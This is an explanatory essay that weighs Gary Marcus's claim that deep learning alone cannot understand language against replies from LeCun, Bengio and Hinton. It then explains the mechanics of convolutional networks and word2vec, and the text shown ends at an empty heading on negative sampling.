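# Deep Learning in Perception and in Language Understanding: Convolutional Networks, Word2vec and the Evidence on Where Each Fails

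## The claim that deep learning alone cannot understand language

Deep learning is the method behind most current artificial intelligence (AI). Engineers take a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and adjust those numbers on examples until the function gives the outputs they want. The method became known for its results in perception. According to a Nature review by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), a deep network in 2012 almost halved the error rate of the best rival methods on ImageNet, a test of sorting photographs from the web into 1,000 categories. Deep networks soon became the dominant method in speech recognition and made rapid progress in translation. Many of their builders expected language understanding and reasoning to follow.

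Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist then at New York University, held that recognising a dog in a photograph and understanding a sentence about a dog are different kinds of problem, and that deep learning would remain untrustworthy with sentences unless it was combined with other methods. At the time, the best image recognisers were convolutional networks, deep models that apply the same small filters at every position in a picture. A common tool for word meaning was word2vec, a shallow model that assigns each word one fixed list of numbers. Comparing success in vision with weakness in language therefore partly meant comparing a deep model with a shallow one, which may account for some of the contrast.

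### Networks, layers and gradient descent

A neural network consists of units that each do a small sum. A unit takes in some numbers $x_1, \dots, x_n$, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results to a constant $b$, and passes the total through a function $f$:

$$y = f(w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

A common choice for $f$ is the rectified linear unit, $f(z) = \max(0, z)$, which leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A layer is a group of units that take the same inputs, and its outputs become the inputs of the next layer. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers.

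The function $f$ must be non-linear, meaning that its graph is not a straight line. If $f$ were linear, extra layers would add nothing, because multiplying by one table of weights $W_1$ and then by another $W_2$ gives the same result as multiplying once by $W_2W_1$. Such a classifier could only split its inputs along a flat boundary. No flat boundary separates the cases where exactly one of two binary inputs, $a$ and $b$, is 1 from the cases where both or neither are. Two non-linear hidden units are enough to separate them. If $h_1 = \max(0, a+b)$ and $h_2 = \max(0, a+b-1)$, then the output $h_1 - 2h_2$ is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise.

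"Deep" refers only to the number of layers in a network. A deep network has several hidden layers, while a shallow model has one or none. LeCun and colleagues illustrate the benefit of depth with the task of telling a white wolf from a Samoyed, a white dog that looks much like one. Two photographs of Samoyeds in different poses can differ in nearly every pixel, while a Samoyed and a wolf in the same pose may differ in few. A shallow classifier working on raw pixels cannot group the two Samoyeds together and exclude the wolf. A stack of 5 to 20 layers can, because each layer can discard a little more irrelevant variation, such as pose, lighting and background, and sharpen the details that distinguish the animals.

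Nobody sets the weights by hand. Training starts from random ones and a measure of error $E$, for instance half the squared difference between the network's output and the right answer. For each weight, the computer works out the gradient, meaning how fast the error would rise if that weight went up slightly, and then moves the weight a small step $\eta$ the other way:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \frac{\partial E}{\partial w}$$

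This is gradient descent. Backpropagation makes it practical by applying the chain rule of calculus from the output layer backwards, which gives the gradient for every weight in a single pass. For the weight on the connection from unit $j$ up to unit $k$, the gradient is $y_j \cdot \partial E/\partial z_k$, where $y_j$ is the output of the lower unit and $z_k$ is the total input to the upper one. If the lower unit outputs 0 on every training example, the gradient is always 0 and the weight never changes. Marcus's oldest argument against neural networks relies on such a case.

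### What Marcus claimed between 2018 and 2022

In 1997 Marcus trained small networks on a very simple rule, which was to output the same number they received as input. The numbers were in binary, with one digit per input unit, and every training example was even. The networks learned those examples and also gave correct outputs for even numbers that were not in the training set, but they always failed on odd numbers. For example, a typical network given 15 (1111) returned 14 (1110).

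The reason lies in the formula above. Even numbers end in 0 in binary, so the last input unit stayed at 0 throughout training, the weights leading from it never changed, and the last output unit learned to stay at 0. A person who sees 0010 go to 0010 and 1000 go to 1000 guesses that every digit gets copied. In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, which became the main statement of his position, Marcus (2018) says the network could interpolate, or fill in between known examples, but could not extrapolate beyond the region where the examples lie. He reports that adding hidden units or hidden layers did not help.

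The experiment is clean, but it supports less than it may seem to. "Copy the first three digits and write a zero" fits the training data just as well as "copy everything", so the network's answer was not wrong, only different from the one a person would give. A network that used the same weights for every digit would have extended the copying rule to the last one. Marcus acknowledges that convolution, which shares weights in this way, solves the part of the problem that concerns objects shifting position in an image, but he argues that language has no such ready-made fix.

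The 2018 paper extends this argument to ten concerns. Deep learning needs a lot of data, whereas a person told once that a "schmister" is a sister between 10 and 21 can immediately say whether they have any. It treats sentences as flat sequences, although clauses can contain other clauses, and the paper rates word2vec and related methods only "modestly successful" at handling this structure. It also struggles with inferences that the text leaves unstated. A system that cannot represent the difference between "John promised Mary to leave" and "John promised to leave Mary" cannot work out who is leaving. Its answers "often cannot be fully trusted", because a network can be right over most of a domain and still be easy to fool.

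These complaints rest on Marcus's argument that deep learning is very good at sorting many signals into few categories when the test resembles the training, but that open-ended language is a different kind of task. ImageNet has 1,000 possible answers, while sentences and their meanings are unlimited, and no training set will contain most of them. Marcus wanted to keep deep learning and join it to symbol manipulation, the kind of processing found in algebra and ordinary computer programs. The rule $x = y + 2$ works for any value of $y$, including values no one has tried, so it extrapolates automatically.

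In *Rebooting AI*, Marcus and Davis (2019) argued to general readers that AI they could trust in homes, cars and doctors' offices would need common sense and deep understanding, not just more statistics. In *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus (2020) gave examples from GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had released in 2019. Told that someone had left clothes at the dry cleaners and not yet collected them, GPT-2 placed the clothes "at my mom's house". Given six frogs on a log, with two leaving and three joining, it put the total at seventeen. Both answers were of the right type, a place and a number, but wrong. Marcus called such competence "pointillistic" because it works in one case and fails in a very similar one, and he predicted that systems without explicit internal models of the world would "forever resemble GPT-2". Language models have long been able to answer these particular questions,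 but his prediction about reliability is harder to settle.

By 2022 Marcus had narrowed his case to three hard problems. His essay for the magazine Noema, *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, lists them as compositionality (building the meaning of a whole from its parts and their arrangement), systematicity (handling new combinations of familiar parts by the old rules) and language understanding. He writes that all of them come down to distribution shift, a difference between the data a model trained on and the data it later encounters. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn had made a formal version of the systematicity argument in 1988. Marcus's new evidence was Minerva, a large Google model that scored 50% on a hard school mathematics exam but still had trouble multiplying four-digit numbers.

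### The reply

LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, who later shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, had made the opposite bet in 2015. Their evidence was translation. One network read an English sentence word by word and compressed it into a vector, a list of numbers; a second network turned the vector into French. Neither contained a rule of grammar, and the pair quickly became competitive with the best existing systems. LeCun and colleagues thought this raised "serious doubts" about whether understanding a sentence requires internal symbols and rules of inference at all. They closed by calling for operations on large vectors to replace rule-based symbol manipulation. (Competitive translation is weaker evidence than they made it, since a system can translate a good deal without drawing a single conclusion from the text.)

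*Deep Learning for AI*, the 2021 Turing lecture by Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, also gives a reason to prefer vectors to symbols. Two symbols in logic can only be the same or different, but two vectors can be similar. If a network stores Tuesday and Thursday as similar vectors, whatever it has learned about one day carries over to the other without further teaching, a kind of generalisation that bare symbols lack.

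The lecture also lists faults that more data and computing power alone would not fix: deep learning needs too many training examples, copes poorly when the distribution shifts, and has had little success with tasks that take a deliberate series of steps. Marcus could agree with most of this list. But Bengio and colleagues group immediate language understanding with object recognition, among the things people do without effort. To fix the faults, they want the network itself to reason and handle abstract variables while still computing with real-valued vectors, so that gradient descent can train the whole system.

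The most direct answer to Marcus came in June 2022, in *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence* by LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning. They review the obstacles that critics had previously said would stop neural networks. Networks of the 1960s could not compute non-linear functions, a problem that backpropagation solved. Later obstacles were, in turn, the difficulty of training, shortages of data and computing power, and a shortage of hand-labelled examples. Researchers overcame each one, and Browning and LeCun expected them to do the same with symbolic reasoning. They argue that people learn to reason with symbols, as children learn long multiplication at school from examples and practice. On this view, symbols are cultural inventions for communicating and don't require a symbol-processing organ in the head, so a network trained on enough examples could learn to use them too.

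They acknowledge that models at the time handled symbols, "but they do not do so reliably". For example, when asked for a beagle in a pink harness chasing a squirrel, the image generator DALL-E 2 sometimes drew a pink beagle or put the harness on the squirrel.

Marcus replied, fairly, that past successes don't guarantee success on the next problem. He also protested that he had never denied symbol manipulation could be learned. In his 2001 book he had called it unlikely but not impossible, and he firmly claimed only that learning must start from something built in. LeCun's own convolution is a very productive built-in constraint of this kind. Polemics aside, the two sides disagree about whether the networks of 2022 already had enough built in. Researchers at large were also divided. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) cites a survey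 of 480 language-processing researchers, in which 51% agreed and 49% disagreed that a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense.

### What "alone" leaves out

That survey question concerns text alone, not deep learning alone. In a second essay, published in August 2022 and quoted by Mitchell and Krakauer, Browning and LeCun wrote that a system trained only on language "will never approximate human intelligence". This was consistent with their view that deep learning is sufficient, since they thought that networks should learn from video and the physical world as well as from text, and that they could do so without a hand-built symbolic module.

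Browning and LeCun disagree with Marcus about what counts as a hybrid. They reserve the term for a system containing a symbol-processing part that gradient descent cannot train, and they treat it as mere semantics whether the program code around a network makes it one. Marcus applies the term to any system that uses both symbols and neural networks, however it acquired the symbols: "a learned hybrid is still a hybrid." His definition is awkward because he could classify a plain network that learned flawless algebra from examples as a hybrid. No success of deep learning could then count against the claim that deep learning alone will fail.

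Deep learning alone means a trained network that answers from its weights, without help from a hand-written program, database or proof checker. A model that multiplies two numbers fits this definition whether it computes the answer entirely in its layers or writes out the steps as text first. If it instead writes a short program and has a computer run it, it is part of a neurosymbolic system, which combines a network with explicit symbol manipulation.

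Some systems are borderline cases. In *Learning Abstractions*, a conversation between LeCun and Manyika (2026), LeCun describes systems in which a language model proposes many answers and a second network rates them and picks the best. He says these are "no longer pure" language models because they search. Both parts are networks, but somebody wrote the search procedure by hand, so he is right by the definition above. LeCun still has doubts about pure language models. He says that however many questions developers train a model on, a long tail of others remains, where a system that seemed brilliant can suddenly look stupid. This criticism comes from deep learning's best-known defender and is close to what Marcus meant by "pointillistic".

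### Three readings of the claim

"Understand" also needs a definition. For testing, it can mean drawing the right conclusions from a text, including when its wording changes but its meaning does not. Some philosophers and linguists will find this definition too weak. To use an example from Mitchell and Krakauer, a person who reads "tickle" knows the sensation, while a language model has only processed the word. *Language Models Understand Us, Poorly* (2022) treats reliable behaviour as necessary for understanding but not sufficient, because a large enough look-up table could also behave reliably. But Marcus claimed that people could not depend on these systems, and the behavioural definition is the relevant one for that claim.

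With the terms fixed, the claim can mean any of three things.

The claim can mean that no setting of a deep network's weights would represent what understanding language requires. Only an analysis of the design or a proof can establish this, because a network that fails after training may just have the wrong weights. A single network that succeeds would refute it. Marcus does not really hold this view, since he accepts that deep networks can in principle represent any finite mapping from inputs to outputs. He doubts that a finite mapping describes language well.

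The claim can mean a failure to learn, in which suitable weights exist but gradient descent on realistic data does not find them. The best evidence on this comes from controlled experiments, in which researchers choose the training data, hold back certain combinations and test on those. Marcus's test with even numbers is a small example. Each result applies only to one network design and one body of data, however, and the next design may overturn it.

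Test scores alone cannot show what a network has learned. *Representation in large language models* (2025) applies an old distinction from linguistics between performance (what a system does) and competence (the knowledge that explains it), and warns against inferring either directly from the other. Mitchell and Krakauer describe how BERT, a Google language model from 2018, came close to human scores on a test of arguments. Researchers then noticed that words such as "not" gave away many of the answers, and once they removed this clue, BERT did no better than guessing. It had learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the data but is not what the task is meant to test. Low scores can also mislead, because a system may have the competence and fail for an unrelated reason. Researchers therefore also look inside networks, for instance with a probe, a simple model trained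 to predict a particular property from the network's internal vectors.

The claim can also mean that deep networks learn much of what understanding requires, but not reliably enough to be trusted. Error rates on new and reworded questions are evidence about this, as is the record of systems in use, and neither requires a theory of what happens inside the networks. But the evidence goes out of date quickly, and how reliable a system must be depends on the stakes. *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), Marcus's essay for the magazine Nautilus, argues that mistakes are acceptable when a phone searches his photographs for a rabbit, but not in radiology or driving.

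Marcus switches between these readings, sometimes within a sentence. In the Noema essay he sorts systems by whether they have symbol manipulation from the start, can acquire it, or cannot acquire it even with adequate training. He puts current deep learning in the last group because, he writes, it has "no (reliable) symbol-manipulating machinery acquired along the way". Placing it there implies that it cannot learn symbol manipulation, but the reason he gives is that it has not learned it. By adding "(reliable)", he weakens the claim further to one of unreliability, which is by far the easiest of the three to defend.

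### Trustworthiness as a measurement

Marcus wrote in 2020 that an AI system people cannot rely on does not deserve their trust, and that reliability is only one of several conditions for trust. It is the one researchers can measure. For the purposes of his claim, a system is trustworthy if it is right at a known, high rate, stays right under irrelevant changes, and says when it does not know the answer.

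Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, give formulas that fit most of this. For stability, they divide accuracy on paraphrased instructions by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. For consistency, they repeat each task several times, find the success rate $p$, and average $(2p-1)^2$ over all tasks. A system that succeeds five times out of five scores 1, while one that succeeds two or three times out of five scores only 0.04. A system that fails every time also scores 1, so consistency means little without accuracy.

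Testing whether a system's confidence shows when it is likely to be wrong takes two measures. Calibration compares stated confidence with results, so a system that reports 90% confidence on a hundred tasks and gets seventy right is off by 20 percentage points. Discrimination measures how often the system is more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one. A system can do well on one measure and poorly on the other. If it reports 70% confidence in every answer and is right 70% of the time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for picking out the mistakes.

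Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two sets of tasks, one for general assistants and one simulating customer service. Over that period, accuracy rose a great deal, but overall reliability rose only a little. Calibration improved noticeably. Rewording an instruction could still change the outcome, though the size of the effect varied widely between models. On the general-assistant tasks, newer models were no better than older ones at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. All of the models could use tools, including a web browser and code execution for the general tasks, so the results do not measure deep learning alone.

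## How a convolutional network recognises images

Deep learning gained its reputation in vision through convolutional networks. Engineers build assumptions about images into these networks before training, chiefly that neighbouring pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. The comparison with language depends partly on how much those assumptions contributed to the networks' success, because Marcus argues that there are no equally convenient assumptions to build in for language.

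### From pixels to a feature map

A computer stores a greyscale photograph as a grid of numbers, one brightness value per pixel. A colour photograph has three such grids, or channels, for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, known as a filter or kernel, across this input. At each position it multiplies every weight by the pixel beneath it, adds up the products and adds a constant $u$. For a 3 by 3 filter $K$ and a one-channel image $X$, the output at row $i$ and column $j$ is

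$$H_{i,j} = u + \sum_{a=-1}^{1}\sum_{b=-1}^{1} K_{a,b}\,X_{i+a,\,j+b}$$

This is the weighted sum that any unit computes, except that it has only nine inputs and uses the same nine weights at every position.

Suppose a 5 by 5 image is dark (0) in its two left columns and bright (1) in the other three. A filter that subtracts the left column of each 3 by 3 patch from the right column will pick out vertical edges. With $u = 0$, the calculation is

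$$\begin{bmatrix}0&0&1&1&1\\0&0&1&1&1\\0&0&1&1&1\\0&0&1&1&1\\0&0&1&1&1\end{bmatrix} \ast \begin{bmatrix}-1&0&1\\-1&0&1\\-1&0&1\end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix}3&3&0\\3&3&0\\3&3&0\end{bmatrix}$$

In the top left patch, the left column holds three 0s and the right column three 1s, so the difference is 3. It is 3 again one step to the right, and 0 one step further, where both columns are bright. The output is a feature map, a grid of numbers recording how strongly each place in the image matches the filter. It is smaller than the image because a 3 by 3 filter fits into a 5 by 5 image in only nine places. Engineers often add a border of zeros around the image so that the feature map is the same size as the original.

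The network then applies the rectified linear unit to the map. If the image went from bright to dark instead, the filter would give −3 at the edge and the rectifier would turn it into 0, so the network needs another filter for such edges. A horizontal edge gives 0 everywhere, because the left and right columns of every patch are identical.

Gradient descent finds the filters. In a demonstration from a free online textbook, Dive into Deep Learning's *Convolutions for Images*, a filter two pixels wide starts with random weights. The training data consist of one small striped image and the map that the edge filter (1, −1) produces from it. After ten steps of gradient descent the weights are about 1.04 and −0.93. (Mathematicians call this sliding operation cross-correlation, since a true convolution flips the filter first. With learned weights the difference has no effect.)

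A real layer has many filters, and each one covers all the input channels at once:

$$H_{o,i,j} = u_o + \sum_{c}\sum_{a}\sum_{b} K_{o,c,a,b}\,X_{c,\,i+a,\,j+b}$$

Here $c$ indexes the input channels and $o$ indexes the output maps. The output maps of one layer become the input channels of the next, so a filter in the second layer can, for example, detect a corner by combining a vertical edge and a horizontal edge.

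### What sharing weights saves

A convolutional layer with 3 by 3 filters can turn a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels into 64 feature maps of the same size. Each map needs 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 weights and one constant, so the layer has 64 × 28 = 1,792 parameters. In a fully connected layer, every output has its own weight for every input. The image contains 150,528 numbers and the maps contain 3,211,264, so a fully connected layer between them would need about 480 billion weights, which would fill nearly two terabytes at four bytes each.

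Much of the saving comes from keeping the connections local. If each output had its own 27 weights for the patch beneath it, the layer would need about 87 million weights. Sharing the weights across all 50,176 positions cuts that to 1,728, plus the 64 constants. Sharing does not reduce the arithmetic, so the layer still performs about 87 million multiplications per image.

Weight sharing is also the only way for a layer of weighted sums to treat every position alike. Dive into Deep Learning's *From Fully Connected Layers to Convolutions* proves this, starting with a row of eight inputs connected to eight outputs by 64 weights. If one input is 1 and the rest are 0, the outputs equal the weights leading from that input. Moving the 1 one place along must move the outputs one place along too, so the weights leading from the next input must be a shifted copy of those from the first. Each weight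 can therefore depend only on the distance and direction between input and output, which leaves 15 different weights. If each output may use only the input at its own position and that input's immediate neighbours, three remain.

Sharing changes what a network can learn from a given set of examples, too. The gradient for a shared weight adds up contributions from every position:

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial K_{a,b}} = \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial E}{\partial H_{i,j}}\, X_{i+a,\,j+b}$$

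In Marcus's network for copying binary numbers, the weights from the last digit never changed. A shared weight stays unchanged only if every contribution to its update is zero, at every position in every image. Because the weights are shared, a network that learns to detect whiskers on the left side of photographs can also detect them on the right without any training examples there. This is generalisation beyond the training data, but only of the kind that the designers chose in advance.

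### From feature maps to class scores

Many networks apply pooling after a convolution, replacing each small window of the feature map with its largest or average value. This makes the output less sensitive to small movements in the image than to larger ones. In the worked example, each row of the feature map is 3, 3, 0, and taking the maximum over every 2 by 2 window gives a 2 by 2 grid of 3s. If the edge in the image moves one pixel to the right, each row of the map becomes 0, 3, 3, but the pooled grid is still all 3s. If the edge moves another pixel, each pooled row becomes 0, 3.

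Pooling windows usually move two places at a time, which halves the height and width of the map and helps later layers cover more of the image. The receptive field of a unit is the set of input pixels that can affect it. One 3 by 3 convolution gives a receptive field 3 pixels wide, a second makes it 5, and each further layer adds 2. At that rate, covering a 224-pixel image would take more than a hundred layers. Pooling between the first two convolutions widens the receptive field after the second from 5 pixels to 8, and each additional pooling step doubles the number of pixels that later convolutions add.

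The eight-layer network that Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs shows how the pieces fit together. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels enters. The first layer applies 96 filters, each 7 by 7 pixels, moving two pixels at a time. After rectifying and pooling, the result is 96 maps of 55 by 55 numbers. Four more convolutional layers reduce this to 256 maps of only 6 by 6. The network then lines up these 9,216 numbers in a single list, passes them through two fully connected layers, and produces one score $s_k$ for each class. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

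$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

With three classes and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The training error for an image is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability assigned to the correct class, so the error is near zero when $p$ is near 1. Backpropagation trains all the layers together, from the edge filters in the first layer to the layer that computes the class scores.

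### What convolution guarantees and what it does not

A layer $f$ is equivariant to shifts if moving the image moves its output by the same amount, and invariant if moving the image leaves its output unchanged. Writing $T_v$ for a shift by $v$ pixels, the definitions are

$$f(T_vX) = T_v f(X) \quad \text{(equivariance)}, \qquad f(T_vX) = f(X) \quad \text{(invariance)}.$$

A map of where the dog is should be equivariant. The answer to "is there a dog?" should be invariant.

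Marcus writes in his 2018 paper that convolution makes networks "innately capture" translational invariance. Convolution guarantees only equivariance, meaning that shifting the input shifts the output, and only when the filter moves one pixel at a time and the object stays away from the borders. Skipping positions breaks the guarantee. For example, max pooling the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 in separate pairs gives 0, 1, 0. If the row is first shifted one place to the right, pooling gives 0, 1, 1, which is not a shifted copy of the first result.

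Invariance has to come from other parts of the network or from training. A network could get it by averaging each final map over all positions, but that discards the location. The network of Zeiler and Fergus instead has fully connected layers at the top, with separate weights for each of the 36 places in the final maps. Its design therefore doesn't ensure the same answer when a dog moves from one side of the image to the other, and the network has to learn the rest in training. Marcus mentions in a footnote that the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest was trained on each image in many different positions and in mirror image, so some of its tolerance to movement came from the data, not just from convolution.

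Convolution does not by itself ensure that a network will recognise an object that is rotated, resized or seen from a different viewpoint. Zeiler and Fergus shifted, enlarged and rotated five images by varying amounts and recorded how the network's output changed. The output was stable when the object moved or changed size, but generally not when it rotated, except for symmetrical objects such as an entertainment centre. Five images are too few to measure the effect reliably, but the design would lead one to expect the failure with rotation. Geoffrey Hinton, whom Marcus quotes, worried that handling changes in viewpoint would become extremely inefficient. Engineers would have to copy the feature detectors for every possible viewpoint or collect labelled pictures of every viewpoint, and the number of copies or pictures needed grows exponentially with the number of kinds of change.

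Full invariance to position is not always desirable. Suppose an image contains one digit in one of nine cells, and the task is to name the cell. A network that treats every position identically and then averages its final maps over all positions cannot do this, because the averaging removes the digit's location.

### Why the assumptions suit images

Nearby pixels usually belong to the same surface, so a small patch contains useful features, such as an edge or a bit of fur. The same feature can appear anywhere in the frame, depending on where the camera was pointed. Parts also combine into larger parts in a regular way. Edges form an eye, and eyes and a nose form a face. This suits a stack of layers with growing receptive fields. Bengio and colleagues think deep networks excel because features in one layer can combine in many ways to form more abstract features in the next. They regard this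 as a form of compositionality, one of the abilities that Marcus says neural networks lack, but they claim only that it works very well for tasks like perception.

Dive into Deep Learning's *Convolutional Neural Networks* illustrates the dependence on neighbouring pixels with a thought experiment. If every picture in a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes has its pixels scrambled in the same way, a fully connected network trained on the scrambled pictures will reach the same accuracy as before, because it treats its inputs as an unordered list. A convolutional network loses its advantage, because the pixels under each filter were not neighbours in the original pictures. Assuming that nearby pixels are related helps because this is true of photographs, but it might not be true of other data.

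### What trained filters respond to

The first layer's filters can be displayed as small pictures because their weights apply directly to pixels. Deeper filters apply to other feature maps, so their weights alone are hard to interpret. To interpret them, Zeiler and Fergus ran an image through the network, kept one strong value in one feature map and set every other value in that layer to zero. They then worked backwards to the pixels, approximately reversing each step. They put pooled values back where the maxima had been, rectified them, and applied flipped copies of the filters. The result is a picture of the structure that produced the chosen value. They did this for each map's nine strongest responses across images that the network had not trained on.

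The second layer responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours. The third responded to textures such as mesh, and to printed text. In the fourth, some maps responded to dogs' faces and others to birds' legs. Maps in the fifth responded to entire objects, such as dogs or keyboards, in various poses. The training data gave only the class of each photograph, with no labels for features such as corners, meshes or legs. The network learned to detect these features through gradient descent.

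Pictures like these are easy to misinterpret. The nine top images for one map in the fifth layer had no obvious object in common, but the map was responding to the grass in the background. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) makes the more general criticism that researchers usually interpret such pictures by eye, so the results are subjective. Nine top images also reveal little about how a map responds to other images.

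Zeiler and Fergus therefore also tested the network by covering parts of images with a grey square. When they covered the face of a Pomeranian, a small fluffy dog, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply. A ball was still visible, and the most likely label became "tennis ball". In the few examples they published, the answer evidently depended on the dog and not just on its surroundings. In another test they covered the same part of the face, for instance the left eye, in pictures of five different dogs. The values in the fifth layer changed more consistently across the dogs than when they covered random areas. This suggests that the layer responds similarly to different dogs' left eyes, although the network was never trained to label eyes.

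A convolutional layer combines values across neighbouring positions and across feature maps. *Rethinking the Role of Spatial Mixing* (2025) left the weights that combine neighbouring positions at their random starting values and trained only those that combine maps. Accuracy was nearly as high as with full training, in both an older and a newer design. Part of the reason may be that a weighted sum of enough random filters can imitate almost any filter, so the trained weights could rebuild edge detectors from random filters. Either way, much of the networks' accuracy seems to come from the local, repeated structure that the engineers chose, and less than one might expect from training each filter.

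### From the Neocognitron to residual networks

The structure came from neuroscience. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had found cells in the visual cortex of cats that respond to edges at a particular angle in a small part of the visual field, and other cells that tolerate small changes in the edge's position. Fukushima (1980), in *Neocognitron*, turned this into a computer model with two alternating kinds of layer. In one, all the cells in a group had the same input weights but covered different positions, as in a feature map. In the other, a cell responded strongly if any of several neighbouring cells below it did, much as in pooling. The model learned without labels. When a pattern appeared, it strengthened the inputs of the most active cells and copied each change to all the cells in the same group.

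In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (1989), Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs used backpropagation and labelled examples to train a similar structure to read digits from zip codes on American mail. The network had 98,442 connections but only 2,578 independent parameters because connections shared weights. It misclassified 3.4% of the test digits. On handwritten digits alone, its error rate fell to 1% when it rejected the 9% of digits it classified with the least certainty. This was an early example of a system that can withhold uncertain answers, but the 1% figure is somewhat flattering because the team chose the cut-offs using the test digits.

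Le Cun and colleagues acknowledged that they had built knowledge of the task into their network. They wrote that good generalisation requires an architecture containing "a certain amount of a priori knowledge about the problem". Marcus agreed with them on this point.

The network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest used the same basic design on a far larger scale. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017, a reprint of their 2012 paper) describes a network with five convolutional layers, three fully connected layers and 60 million parameters. The correct class was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3% of images (the top-5 error), against 26.2% for the runner-up. The assumptions built into convolution had been available since the 1980s, and Bengio, LeCun and Hinton later wrote that, apart from a few novelties such as rectified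 linear units, the network was basically the kind LeCun's group had been developing for years. They credited the victory mainly to the million-plus labelled images that Fei-Fei Li and her collaborators had collected, and to Alex Krizhevsky's efficient use of graphics processors.

Beyond a certain depth, adding layers to a plain convolutional network increased its errors. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) trained plain networks with 18 and 34 layers on ImageNet. The 34-layer network's top guess was wrong more often (28.5% against 27.9%), and it did worse even on its training images. It could have matched the smaller network if its weights had copied those 18 layers and made the extra layers pass their input through unchanged. Gradient descent did not find a solution even that good, so the network failed to learn an answer it could represent.

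He and colleagues fixed it by adding the input of every few layers back to their output. If $F(x)$ is what those layers compute, the block as a whole outputs

$$y = F(x) + x$$

With these residual connections, the layers only have to learn a correction to their input, and if no correction is needed, training can push their weights towards zero. The 34-layer residual network had an error of 25.0%, lower than the 27.9% of its 18-layer counterpart, and it had no more parameters than the plain version. A combination of residual networks with up to 152 layers won the 2015 ImageNet contest with a top-5 error of 3.57%.

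Convolutional networks are no longer the only standard design for image recognition. A recent edition of *Dive into Deep Learning* describes them as "a cornerstone of computer vision alongside vision transformers", which relate distant parts of an image through attention. Some systems combine the two, with a transformer working on features that a convolutional network has extracted. *Benefits of Max Pooling in Neural Networks* reports that modern vision networks have few max-pooling layers, if any. Residual networks had already replaced most pooling with convolutions that skip positions to reduce the size of the feature maps. Weight sharing has lasted better than max pooling. Even a standard vision transformer starts by cutting the image into square patches and applying the same weights to each, which is equivalent to a convolution with very large steps.

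## How word2vec learns vectors from word counts

A computer stores a pixel's brightness as a number, so pixels with close values, such as 200 and 210, look similar. It stores a word as a position in a vocabulary list, where "dog" may be entry 1,042 and "treaty" entry 1,043, so close values don't indicate related words. A network that works with text therefore needs numbers that depend on how words relate to each other.

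Word2vec learns a word's vector from the words that appear near it. Words that often appear near "dog", such as "barking", "leash" and "vet", also tend to appear near "puppy", but seldom near "treaty". In 1954 the linguist Zellig Harris proposed that words in similar contexts have similar meanings, an idea called the distributional hypothesis. *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018) quotes a version from J. R. Firth, who held that a word's meaning is defined by "the company it keeps". A word embedding is a vector that represents a word and that a program has learned from the words around it.

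### Predicting a word's neighbours

Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google released word2vec as free software in 2013. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) describes its two training methods. Both start with arbitrary vectors and adjust them by gradient descent until they predict well which words occur together. Nobody has to label anything, because the text supplies the right answers.

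The first method, continuous bag-of-words (CBOW), predicts a word from the words around it. To predict "dog" in the sentence "She heard the neighbour's dog barking at the postman", CBOW looks up the vectors of the four words before it and the four after it, averages them, and uses the average to score every word in the vocabulary. Training then adjusts the vectors so that "dog" scores higher. The method is called "bag-of-words" because averaging ignores word order.

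The second method, skip-gram, reverses the task and uses "dog" to predict each of its neighbours. At every word in the text, the program picks a random window size between 1 and a maximum such as 10, and makes one training example from each neighbour in the window. If it picks 2 at "dog", it trains "dog" to predict "the", "neighbour's", "barking" and "at". With a maximum of 10, an immediate neighbour is always in the window and a word ten places away is in it a tenth of the time, so close neighbours appear in more training examples.

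Skip-gram training tries to make the real neighbours as probable as possible. If $D$ is the list of all training examples from a text of $T$ words, each consisting of a centre word $w$ and one neighbour $c$, the quantity to maximise is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{(w,c)\in D}\log p(c\mid w)$$

The probability comes from two vectors per word. Word $w$ has a vector $v_w$ for when it is the centre word and another, $u_w$, for when it is a neighbour. The score for a pair is the dot product of the two relevant vectors, which means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The softmax function, which also turns an image network's scores into class probabilities, does the rest:

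$$p(c\mid w)=\frac{e^{u_c\cdot v_w}}{\sum_{c'} e^{u_{c'}\cdot v_w}}$$

The sum in the denominator takes a lot of computation because it runs over the whole vocabulary. A vocabulary can have 692,000 words, while ImageNet has 1,000 classes. With vectors of 300 numbers, a single training example would take 692,000 dot products, or about 208 million multiplications, and a billion words of text contain several billion examples.

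### Negative sampling and subsampling

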